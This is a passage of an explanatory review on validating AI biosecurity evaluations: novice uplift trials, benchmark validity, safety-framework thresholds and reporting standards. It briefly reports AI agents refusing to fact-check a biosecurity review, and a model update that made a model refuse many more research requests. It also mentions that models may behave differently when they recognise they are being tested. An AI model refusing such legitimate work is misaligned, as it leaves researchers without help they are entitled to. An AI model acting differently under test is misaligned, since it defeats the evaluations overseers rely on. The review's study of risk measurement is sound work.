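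A far larger trial ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues at the research group Active Site, reported the results in February 2026. Of the 153 participants, 77 could use AI and the internet, and 76 could use only the internet. Most were undergraduates, and about half were studying a biological subject, but none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques.

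Participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and worked alone on five tasks. They knew the goal of each task but had no instructions, and they had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, mainly those available in June 2025. GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the end. The researchers used versions without safety classifiers, the separate filters that block hazardous requests, so the results reflect the models' capabilities rather than the help an ordinary customer would have received.

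The design dealt with several common weaknesses of uplift studies. The team registered its main outcome in advance, and the staff who assessed the work did not know who had used AI. Everyone had four hours of training in how to use AI before learning which group they were in. (One of the funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers. It had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design.)

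The primary outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five people without it (6.6%) did so. The trial therefore found no sign that AI helped novices complete the full sequence, but with so few successes it could not rule out a substantial effect in either direction. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it.

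Success at individual tasks was a secondary matter:

| Outcome | Difference with AI | 95% confidence interval | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All three core tasks (primary)** | −1.4 points | −9.9 to +6.9 | 0.79 |
| Core task: growing cells | +13.6 points | −1.8 to +28.1 | 1.25 |
| Core task: working with DNA | −2.8 points | −14.9 to +9.2 | 0.85 |
| Core task: final production step | +6.3 points | −5.2 to +17.8 | 1.54 |
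| Measurement task | +3.8 points | −5.6 to +13.4 | 1.58 |
| Preparatory task | +4.2 points | −8.6 to +16.9 | 1.05 |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of people without it. Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, the gap on this task was wider, at 79.7% to 62.5%, and was statistically significant. That result still calls for some caution, because the researchers tested several outcomes, which makes it more likely that one will look significant by chance, and used one-sided tests, which make it easier to find a significant benefit.

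Other results also suggested that AI helped. People with AI finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner than those without it. Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and a higher share of the AI group completed each step in all but one case. This matters even though the AI group did not complete more tasks within eight weeks, because someone who gets further before failing may be more likely to succeed with extra time.

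The researchers also combined the results from all five tasks in one statistical model. It estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62 and about an 85% probability that the effect was positive. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the primary outcome, but it makes better use of the data. It suggests that AI gives a modest benefit and that a very large one is unlikely, at least for these people, models and tasks.

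The trial was less informative than its designers had hoped because the work was much harder than anyone expected. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, while outside experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the observed success rates, the researchers had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. But far more people than expected managed to grow cells without AI, even though specialists consider this a skill that beginners need to learn from someone experienced.

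How participants used the models helps to explain the small effect. They sent an average of 23 messages a day, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, even though much of the work depended on judging how something looked. Heavier users were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. On the DNA task, the models often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with AI made their first request for materials sooner, but they got it right at about the same rate as people without AI.

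Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to think it was helping them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. For physical skills, watching someone do the job may be better than reading a description of it.

### High test scores and uncertain effects

Chan and colleagues compare Hong's trial with Zhang's study and suggest that uplift may be much greater for digital work than for physical work. Differences between generations of AI cannot explain much of the gap, because many of the same models were available in both studies, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

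Chance probably does not explain the whole gap between these results either. Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy rose to about 3.5 times the baseline, with a plausible range starting at around 2.4. The combined laboratory estimate was 1.4, with a range ending at 2.62, so the two ranges barely overlap. But the studies differed in their participants, scoring and baselines. For example, 55% of the internet group grew cells successfully, so no model could have raised success on that task by a factor of more than about 1.8.

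Some researchers take the gap as a sign that benchmarks overstate the danger from novices. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language and include the relevant details, whereas a novice has to work out what to ask. Hong and colleagues suggest this may explain why AI can speed up trained scientists while doing little for novices.

Hands-on trials can also understate the danger. Those published so far have been too small to detect moderate effects reliably. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case. Their participants had only brief training in using AI, and newer tools built for biology make fewer of the sequence errors that hindered participants in the DNA task. A determined person could also spend far longer than the trial's eight weeks. But the trial was easier than real life in some ways, because the researchers supplied the laboratory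 and materials and let people work on the tasks separately.

These studies also tested older models. The Los Alamos pilot used one from 2024, and the Active Site trial mostly used models from the first half of 2025. By September 2026 the best models had gone from beating most virologists on the VCT to beating all of them, and had become much better at carrying out long tasks on a computer. SecureBio's specialists judged that GPT-5.6 Sol gave experts meaningful help with dual-use work, although it still needed human judgement. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* reports that Claude Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. Neither assessment comes from a randomised trial, but both concern models considerably more capable than those novices used in the summer of 2025.

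The laboratory evidence gives good reason to doubt that a high benchmark score translates directly into practical ability for a beginner, but it is much weaker evidence that a beginner with a late-2026 model would do as poorly as the participants in 2025. Estimating today's uplift requires extrapolating either from current benchmarks to human performance or from an old trial to current models, and there is little data to support either step. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* tried to derive a common numerical threshold for biological risk but found the public evidence too thin to support one.

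MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of one of Anthropic's decisions, notes that the company already treats several of its models as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training. Anthropic's assessments now concentrate on whether a model could replace or greatly speed up expert researchers. In June 2026 the company judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed its threshold for help with novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. The Los Alamos and Active Site trials cannot settle whether a model could replace or greatly speed up experts, because both recruited beginners.

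## Validating a measure before the capability exists

When a benchmark and a laboratory trial give conflicting results, developers need to decide which is the better guide to the danger. Psychologists and educational researchers have long faced a similar problem, because nobody can observe intelligence or reading ability directly. They ask how valid a test is, meaning how well it measures what it is supposed to measure and supports the conclusions people draw from it. They usually check this by comparing test results with what happens later. Developers can't rely on that check for biological misuse, because everyone is trying to prevent the misuse from ever happening.

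### Validity and reliability

Suppose a country makes learner drivers take a written exam on road signs and right of way.

A driving exam has construct validity to the degree that it measures driving ability (the "construct") and not something else. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* distinguishes two ways a test can fall short. In "construct underrepresentation", the test covers only part of the ability, so a learner can get full marks without being able to steer. In "construct-irrelevant variance", something other than the ability affects the score, so a good driver might fail because she reads slowly.

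Predictive validity is the degree to which scores predict later results. The licensing authority could check it by following all exam candidates for five years and seeing whether those with higher marks had fewer accidents.

Reliability means consistency. An exam is reliable if a learner who takes it twice in a week gets about the same mark both times, whoever marks it.

A test can be reliable without being valid. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how AI safety tests go wrong, points out that a benchmark can give the same score every time while missing much of the ability it is meant to measure. The Virology Capabilities Test seems fairly reliable, since OpenAI and SecureBio ran it separately on GPT-6 Astra and got scores two points apart. But their agreement doesn't show how much the model would help someone in a laboratory.

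Other biology benchmarks have more obvious problems with construct validity. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) found that only four of the eight AI companies they examined had published any information about testing for biological risk. One common benchmark plants errors in published procedures and asks the model to find them. Ho and Berg doubted that planted errors resemble the ones people make, and noted that anyone using such a procedure could look up the correct version. They considered the virology test much more informative because it targets practical knowledge that is hard to look up.

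A test also needs content validity, meaning that it covers enough of the subject. Meta's biological and chemical tests cover knowledge and experimental design, and its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that other abilities could matter in real use. Such gaps are common in AI testing. According to one review that *EvalSafetyGap* cites, 27% of benchmarks relied at least partly on convenience sampling, which means using whatever material was easy to get.

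Trials with human participants need internal validity, meaning that only access to AI caused the difference between the groups. A practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that cheating is a greater worry here than in a drug trial, because people in the comparison group can easily open a chatbot but can't easily get an experimental drug. External validity is the degree to which a result holds for other people and settings. Even with a larger budget, researchers could not recruit the attackers they are concerned about, so they study students or professionals, whose motives and constraints are different.

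### Safety frameworks as measuring instruments

A developer's safety framework turns many test results into one classification, and that classification can be valid or invalid too. *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) examines these frameworks as measurement models, which are statistical models that connect something unobservable to things researchers can observe. For example, nobody can see how likely a prisoner is to reoffend, but a model can estimate it from data such as criminal history.

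Kasirzadeh focuses on the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023. She reads it as a way to measure catastrophic risk from AI, which cannot be observed directly. The indicators include a model's capabilities, results on specific tasks, red-teaming findings, and deployment setting. The output is an AI Safety Level on an ordinal scale, so a higher number means more risk but does not show how much more. The classification is valid if the level reflects the real risk, and reliable if different evaluators would give the same model the same level.

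Kasirzadeh identifies six neglected problems, beginning with the policy's definition of a catastrophe as large-scale devastation "directly caused by an AI model" that would not have happened otherwise. This definition applies to one model at a time, although an attacker might combine several that each look safe. It also leaves out indirect causes, and her examples of these include AI setting off an international arms race. The word "directly" is a problem for biology too, because a person would still have to do the laboratory work. On a strict reading, it is unclear whether any biological attack would count.

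The scale also had no top level. The policy left the details of level 4 and above for later, whereas the laboratory biosafety levels that loosely inspired it stop at four. Kasirzadeh worries that undefined levels let a company put off safety measures indefinitely. The concern is fair, but a company that defined the highest levels in 2023 would have been guessing about abilities that no model yet had.

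The policy also gave "thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage" as examples of devastation, but Kasirzadeh finds no rigorous justification for those figures. A company might argue for a higher death toll in the definition to keep its model at a lower level. She wants international groups that include AI researchers, ethicists and economists to set and justify the numbers.

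The remaining two problems Kasirzadeh identifies concern testing and accountability. Red-teaming depends on the testers' skill and imagination, and passing it cannot rule out every kind of misuse. Developers may also place a dangerous model at too low a level (a false negative). She suggests tying a developer's financial obligations to the accuracy of its classifications. That would give companies a reason to be careful, but someone would have to know the correct classification before penalising a company for getting it wrong.

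Anthropic has since revised its policy, so some of these criticisms apply to wording no longer in force. But nobody has found an independent way to check a classification, which affects every framework of this type.

### The argument from missing cases

The difficulty can be set out as an argument with four premises:

1. Researchers normally validate a measure against known cases of the outcome it is supposed to predict.
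2. There are no known cases of an AI-enabled biological catastrophe, and nobody could justify producing one.
3. Developers and governments therefore use proxies, such as harmless tasks, expert judgement and forecasts.
4. Nobody has tested the link between those proxies and the outcome.

If all four are true, nobody can show that a threshold set today is in the right place.

Researchers and developers acknowledge that capability tests are limited as measures of risk. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes capabilities as indicators of risk, not measures of it, and notes that many AI risks have no historical precedent. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) explains that its evaluators used benchmarks as a proxy for real-world uplift because they had no comprehensive human studies.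 Even SecureBio, which builds such tests, accepts in *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* that the link between test performance and potential for harm is poorly understood.

Anthropic's trial for Claude Opus 4 shows how hard it is to defend a particular threshold. According to Ho and Berg, the company would have considered the added risk significant if people with the model scored five times as high as people with only the internet. But the internet group averaged 25%, so the AI group would apparently have needed 125% to reach the threshold. That might make sense if scores could exceed 100%, but Anthropic had not published the scale or explained where the threshold came from. Gupta and colleagues report that the measured ratio was 2.53. Anthropic said it was "not sure how uplift measured on an evaluation translates into real world uplift", and applied stricter protections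 anyway.

### Evidence other than known cases

Structured expert judgement, like known cases, can support a measure. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses it to estimate the risks of nuclear power plants. Both Murray and colleagues and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) treat this as a precedent for AI.

The comparison is useful, but nuclear engineers have more data. Pumps and valves fail often enough to count, and engineers can study real accidents. Experts on AI and biology rarely find out whether their estimates were right. One exception is the Active Site trial, where outside experts and forecasters had predicted how many novices would finish the core tasks. Their forecasts were nearly double the observed rate for the internet group and about five times the observed rate for the AI group. Few people finished in either group, so the true rates are uncertain, but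 the result gives little support for using expert judgement in place of data.

Another approach is to check whether several imperfect measures agree. *EvalSafetyGap* calls this convergent evidence, meaning that scores on one test should rise and fall with scores on other tests of the same ability. Developers do something similar when they base a decision on several types of evidence. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* draws on tests of knowledge and of work done with tools, refusal rates, and a human uplift study. It concludes that Beam adds an immaterial amount to biological weapons capability compared with openly available models.

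Agreement is most convincing when the measures have different weaknesses. Ten thermometers hanging in direct sunlight will agree with one another, and they will all read too high. Most biological evaluations have a weakness in common, because they test written or computer-based work. Ho and Berg note that the people most sceptical about the danger think the main obstacles are hands-on skill and access to laboratories. A dozen written tests could all show alarming results without giving those sceptics any reason to change their minds. (Ho and Berg suspect that the sceptics overstate the importance of hands-on skill, because much unwritten expertise is not physical.)

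So far, the different methods have not converged. The studies that Gupta and colleagues compare range from no detectable uplift to a fourfold gain, on different tasks with different participants. Developers can use convergent evidence to judge fairly well whether one model is more capable than another, but not to determine how much capability is unacceptable.

Real incidents might be less conclusive evidence than one would expect. SecureBio thinks the first people to use AI successfully in an attack would probably be close to succeeding without it. Investigators would then have to show that AI made the difference, and investigations of past biological attacks took years even without that question. If a company stops someone at an early stage, as Anthropic says it may have done in five cases, nobody learns whether that person would have succeeded. Years without an attack also would not show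 whether a threshold was well placed or unnecessarily strict.

### What a failed test can rule out

Proxies are more useful for ruling danger out than for establishing it. Ho and Berg regard a low score on a biology benchmark as a good sign that a model adds little risk, but a high score as highly ambiguous. SecureBio similarly argues that benchmarks can serve as "rule-out evidence", because a model that clearly lacks some piece of knowledge probably can't provide help that depends on it.

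Failing an easy test can be much more informative than passing it. Suppose, using invented figures, that testers think there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous. They give it an easy test that a dangerous model would pass 99% of the time and a harmless one 60% of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 0.3%. If it passes, the chance rises only to about 15%, because many harmless models pass too.

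Researchers can validate a measure before the capability exists only if the test is easier than the dangerous task and measures something the task requires. A model that fails a test of one method might still be able to help with another, and a practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that researchers have to restrict a misuse scenario to a few pathways to study it at all. The user may also supply what the model lacks, so a gap in the model's knowledge that could stop a beginner might make no difference to a specialist who wants help with something else.

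The rule-out argument also depends on the 99% figure, which nobody can measure without a collection of models already known to be dangerous. Testers therefore have to justify it from the content of the test. Their case is persuasive when the test is very basic, because a model that cannot explain elementary biology is unlikely to be much help with advanced work. It is weaker for a test that experts often fail.

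It is even riskier to treat a null result from a human trial as ruling out risk. SecureBio notes that if a trial is too short, too hard or too small, people may read the result as "no risk" when the design could not have detected the risk.

Using failed tests to rule out dangerous capabilities was most useful when models were weak. Leading models now pass many of the easier tests, so developers increasingly have to interpret high scores, for which benchmarks give the least guidance. Some failures are still informative, such as GPT-6 Astra's results on tests that involve predicting unpublished experiments, but they can rule out a capability only until a model passes.

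### Checking one link at a time

If nobody can test the whole connection between a proxy and a catastrophe, researchers might still test parts of it. Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, makes that connection the main subject of a review. Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia who has worked in and around biodefence for about 15 years, asks what biosecurity evaluations measure and how far those measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk. He also covers the work that remains to be done to connect the two. (Checking the review was a small demonstration of how awkward this research can be. Turner asked a group of AI agents to verify his facts, and nearly every model he tried refused at some point because of the subject.)

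His earlier post *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) looks at one part of the connection, the step from written answers to laboratory work. It compares the two large novice studies of February 2026 and concludes that intellectual barriers are falling faster than physical ones. A large gain on the written proxy can therefore come with a small or undetectable gain in laboratory work, at least for beginners using 2025 models.

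Researchers can also check narrower links. *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk by a member of SecureBio's AI team, describes tests of AI-written procedures in a real laboratory. These tests give direct evidence of whether procedures that look plausible actually work, but they don't show whether a novice could carry them out.

Murray and colleagues propose a more systematic version, in which researchers divide a path to harm into steps and estimate how AI changes the chance of success at each one. They tried it on cybercrime, where good benchmarks already existed. They showed experts five tasks of increasing difficulty from a cybersecurity benchmark. For each task, the experts estimated the chance that a criminal group would succeed in creating malicious software if that task were the hardest one its AI model could solve.

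The experts started from professional forecasters' estimate of a 25% chance of success without AI. They put the chance at 30–35% with the models then available, and at 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks on the benchmark. Decision-makers can use these figures to interpret a benchmark score. But the figures cover only one step of a six-step scenario, only seven experts answered all the questions, and the group had 15 minutes for each task. Murray and colleagues excluded two experts who had misunderstood the question, and still found large disagreements among the others.

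*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* recommends this type of mapping to translate benchmark performance into biological risk. It would take much more work than the pilot. Full risk models often contain tens of quantities, according to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, and experts have to estimate each one at five levels of AI capability.

Errors in these estimates can also build up. Suppose a path has five steps, and each estimate could be wrong by a factor of two. If the errors are independent, they will partly cancel, and the final figure will typically be off by a factor of about five. If experts make the same mistake at every step, perhaps because they overestimate what novices can do, it could be off by a factor of 32. Dividing up the path makes it easier to see where the uncertainty comes from and which step most needs an experiment, even when the final figure is too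 uncertain to use.

SecureBio suggests borrowing a method from vaccine research. Once trials have linked a certain level of antibodies to protection from a disease, researchers can use a blood test to estimate how well a new vaccine will work, without waiting to see who falls ill. The antibody level is called a correlate of protection. SecureBio hopes to find "correlates of uplift" by recording in detail how people use AI during a laboratory trial, then matching their successes and failures to benchmark questions. For example, if a model led participants into a common mistake, testers could check whether its successor repeats it. The results of a few expensive trials could then support many cheaper tests.

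This seems the most promising of the replies because it would replace some expert guesswork with observations, but it is still far from working. A correlation across models requires several trials, and SecureBio considers only one so far, Active Site's, large enough to count. A reader who commented on the proposal pointed out that researchers would have to assume that a newer model would have given a better answer and that the better answer would have changed the result.

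Vaccine researchers can validate an antibody test against the disease itself, because some people in their trials catch it, whereas uplift researchers could validate a benchmark only against success at harmless laboratory work. That would be better than no validation, but they would still have to rely on judgement about the remaining steps from laboratory success to a catastrophe.

### Safety margins

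Developers do not need to know exactly where the danger begins if they act well before it. Kasirzadeh recommends this early action for the higher safety levels, at least until evaluation methods are more robust. She would place models in stricter categories at lower estimated risk, demand more evidence before release, and have companies deploy in small stages. She bases this on the precautionary principle, under which anyone proposing a possibly catastrophic action must show that it is safe. Anthropic and OpenAI followed a milder version in 2025, when they added safeguards without firm evidence that their models had crossed a threshold. Ho and Berg thought Anthropic was largely justified, though they did not think its tests provided strong evidence of danger.

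A safety margin can absorb a good deal of error, but someone has to decide how large to make it. Bridge engineers can load a beam until it breaks and set a limit well below that point. AI developers have no breaking point to measure from, so if they set a threshold 20 points below experts' scores on a benchmark, they don't know whether those 20 points correspond to a large difference in risk or a trivial one.

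SecureBio observes that benchmark scores tend to improve predictably, but usefulness can jump once a model becomes good enough for a particular job, as happened with AI coding agents. A margin that looks comfortable on the test might then disappear within one generation of models. In *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment*, however, SecureBio expects dangerous biological capability to emerge along a spectrum of uplift rather than at a single clear line, because physical work slows everything down. These expectations could both be right, since uplift could grow gradually overall and still jump for particular tasks or users, but they suggest different margins.

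If risk does rise gradually, there may be no "right" threshold to find through better measurement. Validation could show how much added risk comes with each threshold, but society would still have to decide how much to accept in return for a model's benefits, and a stricter threshold would withhold useful help from more medical researchers. Kasirzadeh similarly thinks that defining a catastrophe raises questions of authority and power as well as method.

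Romero-Severson and colleagues prefer detailed description to hypothesis tests, and argue that regulators and designers do not currently need a single "go/no-go" answer from uplift studies. However, uplift results already influence decisions about model releases, as they did with Claude Opus 4, and a company has to choose one set of safeguards or another.

### Saturation, weak elicitation and outdated trials

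Even a well-validated test would not stay useful for long. A benchmark becomes saturated when many models score near the top, so its results no longer separate them. Ho and Berg found that most publicly described biology benchmarks were already saturated by June 2025.

Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, studied the problem for RAND using item response theory. This is a method from educational testing that starts from the idea that some questions reveal more than others about the person taking a test, as Ai2, an AI research institute, explains. A common version gives the chance of a correct answer as

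P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the ability of the person or model, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates stronger from weaker performers. The information that a question provides about ability is a² × P × (1 − P). It is greatest when the chance of a correct answer is 50%. At 98%, the same question provides only about one-thirteenth as much.

Ellison and colleagues found that many tasks in the biology benchmarks no longer provide useful information, but that a set of harder tasks still distinguishes between models. Recent gains have been concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers believe are relevant to real-world risk. An overall score can hide these gains because it also includes easy questions that every model answers correctly.

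Test developers can write harder questions, but they have to validate each new benchmark separately. SecureBio is fairly unconcerned about this, since benchmarks usually last for a few generations of models and testers can run the old and new ones together for a while to keep a continuous record of progress. SecureBio acknowledges, however, that this short lifespan limits how thoroughly anyone can validate a benchmark before it is retired.

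Weak elicitation creates a different error by understating what a model can do. A model may do better with web search, specialised software, extra training or more carefully written instructions, so its score is usually a minimum. A determined user with plenty of time could get more out of it than a standard test. Scores can also be too high, for instance if the answers have leaked into the training data. Bengio and colleagues warn that models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested.

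Poor elicitation does the most damage when a test is used to rule out danger. In the earlier example, a dangerous model would pass the easy test 99% of the time. If careless testing reduced that to 80%, and nothing else changed, a failed test would leave about a 5% chance that the model was dangerous, instead of 0.3%. The score would look the same in both cases, so anyone relying on it would need to know how hard the testers had tried.

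Human trials are harder to keep up to date than benchmarks. SecureBio estimates that a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop and much less to run again. A trial large enough to produce a clear result costs millions, so researchers might manage one a year, but not one for every model release. They also can't just repeat an old trial with a new model, because they need new participants, and people will have become more used to working with AI by then.

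The model can change during a trial. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that the model in a planned study started refusing many more requests after an update, and that the researchers could no longer access the earlier version. If this happened halfway through a three-month trial, the result would combine data from two systems. Practitioners want developers to guarantee access to a fixed version throughout a study.

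Another reader of SecureBio's proposal observed that if one model provides uplift, its more capable successors presumably do too, and the question becomes whether their safeguards hold. A finding of no uplift doesn't carry over to the next model in this way. Developers who rely on null results therefore have to keep running new trials, while a single convincing positive result could justify safeguards for several generations of models.

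## What there is to agree on, from terms to thresholds

Nobody has a fully validated test of biological risk, so developers and governments are trying to agree on how to use the imperfect ones they have. They could agree on any of four things: what the terms mean, how to run a test, how to report it, and what result should lead to action.

Parties can agree on one of these without agreeing on the others. Two countries might measure cars' braking distances in the same way and publish the results in the same format, yet ban different cars. The situation in AI and biology is closer to the reverse, because the leading developers have promised to act at levels of danger that sound alike but test for them in ways that outsiders often cannot compare.

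### What the terms mean

In 2024 the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, published a taxonomy that classifies biological safety evaluations by method and domain. The method can be a benchmark, a red-team exercise, or a controlled study such as an uplift trial. The domain is mostly the kind of ability under test. The Forum names four: general scientific knowledge, scientific reasoning (such as interpreting a graph), hazardous biological knowledge, and automated processes, in which the model carries out steps itself instead of describing them.

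A reader needs both dimensions to interpret a result. "The model passed a biology benchmark" could mean that it can recall textbook facts or that it can do part of a research project unaided. The Forum also separates tests of what a model can do from tests of its safeguards. Testers usually run the capability tests before adding safeguards, because otherwise a low score might only show that the model refused to answer.

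The Forum listed 18 public papers and reports that describe or mention such evaluations. Twelve used benchmarks, six used red-teaming and six used controlled studies; some used more than one. RAND's 2024 planning study counts as both red-teaming and a controlled study, because its teams played attackers and some worked without a model.

The categories suit benchmarks better than trials with people. All four domains describe something a model knows or does, whereas the Active Site trial measured whether novices could finish laboratory tasks. The trial is a controlled study, but it doesn't clearly fit any of the domains.

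Organisations also disagree about what "uplift" means. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, RAND uses it for any increase in human performance from access to AI, while the British institute uses it for help that bad actors might get with harmful tasks. Anthropic uses it much as the British institute does but doesn't define how to measure it. OpenAI has used it for improvements from one model version to the next, which involve no human users, though its own 2024 trial used the word in the ordinary sense. A government could not sensibly combine "uplift" figures from all four.

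Terms are probably the easiest thing to agree on, because no company has to change a test or delay a release. But agreeing on them would leave most of the disagreement unresolved.

### How to run a test

Shared terms would not settle whether GPT-6 Astra passed OpenAI's tacit-knowledge test, since the answer depends on how the scorer treats refusals.

Trials with human participants involve many more choices of this sort. *Principles and Guidelines* offers 33 guidelines for these trials under five principles. Four are types of validity: construct, internal, external, and "statistical conclusion validity", which concerns whether the numbers are strong enough to support the claim. The fifth is transparency.

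Many of the guidelines are practical. Researchers should keep the model version fixed, watch for people in the comparison group who use AI anyway, and decide beforehand which subgroups they will compare, including people with different amounts of AI experience. They should also be able to state their main finding in a standard sentence that gives the participants, the task, the type of AI access, the size of the effect, the comparison and the period.

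For the Active Site trial, that sentence would read roughly: "Among novices attempting three core laboratory tasks over eight weeks, access to mid-2025 models changed the completion rate by −1.4 percentage points compared with internet access alone (95% confidence interval −9.9 to +6.9)." Applying the result to experts, or to a model from late 2026, would require further evidence. The format makes it harder to present a narrow finding as "AI does not help people do biology".

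The guidelines also tie the strength of a claim to how far others can check it. At the lowest of four levels, researchers disclose what they did. At the second they share their data, code and plans, and at the third an independent party verifies them. The highest level requires other people to repeat the work by rerunning the analysis, trying a different reasonable analysis, or recruiting new participants. Reanalysis can give a different result from the original. In one large project in the social and behavioural sciences, 74% of reanalyses reached the same broad conclusion as the original study, but only 34% came close to its numerical estimate, which matters for any threshold defined by a number.

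Few teams could meet all 33 guidelines. The guidelines depend on one another, so a strength in one area does not make up for a gap in another, and a team that adopts only the convenient ones may gain little. Nobody has yet shown that following them produces better studies, as *Principles and Guidelines* acknowledges. The paper describes itself as a starting point for a standard and recommends expert review and pilot testing before anyone uses the framework to inform policy.

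### How to report it

Developers can agree on what to disclose about a test even if they run different ones. *STREAM (ChemBio)* is a standard of this type for the model reports that companies publish alongside new models. Its developers consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. The result is a checklist in six parts, with examples of good practice and a three-page template:

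| Part | What a report should disclose |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The threat model behind the test, what results would rule a dangerous capability in or out, and a sample question with a response |
| Construction and scoring | The number and type of questions, how the grading criteria were written, and who or what graded the answers |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, and how testers tried to draw out the model's ability |
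| Model performance | Typical scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | Who the human comparison group were and how they worked, or why there was none |
| Interpretation | The overall conclusion, what evidence would overturn it, and any notable disagreement about it |

The last part is the most demanding. It includes predictions of how models will perform in the near future and the amount of time staff had to interpret the results before release. A company that had one day to study its results could still comply, but it would have to disclose that.

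Some omissions are easy to miss without a checklist. For example, OpenAI converted a published multiple-choice test to written answers when it evaluated its o3 model. *STREAM* accepts that such a change can make a test more useful, but outsiders cannot interpret the new scores unless the company documents the change. Where details would be dangerous to publish, the standard lets a company show them to an independent body, such as a national institute, and publish that body's statement instead.

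*STREAM* covers only the quality of reporting, not the quality of the test or the conclusions drawn from it. A company could describe a poor benchmark perfectly and get full marks. The main checklist applies only to benchmarks, and there is only preliminary guidance for human trials, so *STREAM* would not have required Anthropic to explain the puzzling fivefold threshold in its trial for Claude Opus 4.

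The wider record suggests that the reporting of AI evaluations needs help, although plenty of advice already exists. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 52 papers published between 2020 and 2025 that propose ways to evaluate AI or report the results. It found 730 recommendations, an average of 14 per paper, and sorted them into five stages: design, preparation, execution, later maintenance and reporting.

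They then built a tool that gathers published results on AI benchmarks, not only biological ones. It covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and more than 100,000 results. In 96.5% of cases, the record lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce the score. The typical benchmark had only 10.7% of its documentation fields filled in. The tool may have missed some public information, but that is unlikely to explain all the blanks.

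More worryingly, 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark had a result from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than 5% about half the time. A reader who sees only a developer's score usually cannot tell whether another tester would have got the same one.

Reuel and colleagues also note that people have not widely adopted earlier reporting forms, partly because filling them in duplicates work, so the new tool collects what it can automatically and accepts incomplete records. However, it can collect only published information. Many of the 730 recommendations concern decisions such as pilot runs and commitments made before testing, which often do not appear in a finished report. *STREAM* asks companies for some of this information directly, but relies on them to provide it.

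### The developers' current thresholds

Agreement on terms, methods and reporting would still leave open what result should make a company act. Three leading developers set out their answers in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Anthropic's current version took effect in July 2026 and Google's dates from April 2026, while OpenAI's wording is from April 2025. Each has two levels that cover biological weapons. (The levels also cover chemical weapons, and Google's include radiological and nuclear ones.)

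| Level | Who gets the help | What the help makes possible | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: non-novel weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree | Making or obtaining, and deploying, weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage | Not stated |
| Anthropic: novel weapons | A well-resourced team | Work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists, with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse | The best AI models of 2023 |
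| OpenAI: High | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Creating known threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI: Critical | Experts, or no one if the model works alone | Developing a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the whole process without human intervention | Not stated |
| Google: tracked level | People or groups with low to medium resources | Attacks that could cause significant but not severe harm | No generative AI |
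| Google: critical level | People or groups with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" in set scenarios | No generative AI |

The companies' thresholds lead to different actions. OpenAI will not release a "High" model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and it requires safeguards for a "Critical" model even during development. At its first level, Anthropic keeps at least its existing "ASL-3" protections, which include filters on hazardous requests and controls on who can bypass those filters. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic commits to these protections whatever its competitors do. At the second level, Anthropic extends the protections to more uses of the model and shares its concerns about specific threats with policymakers.

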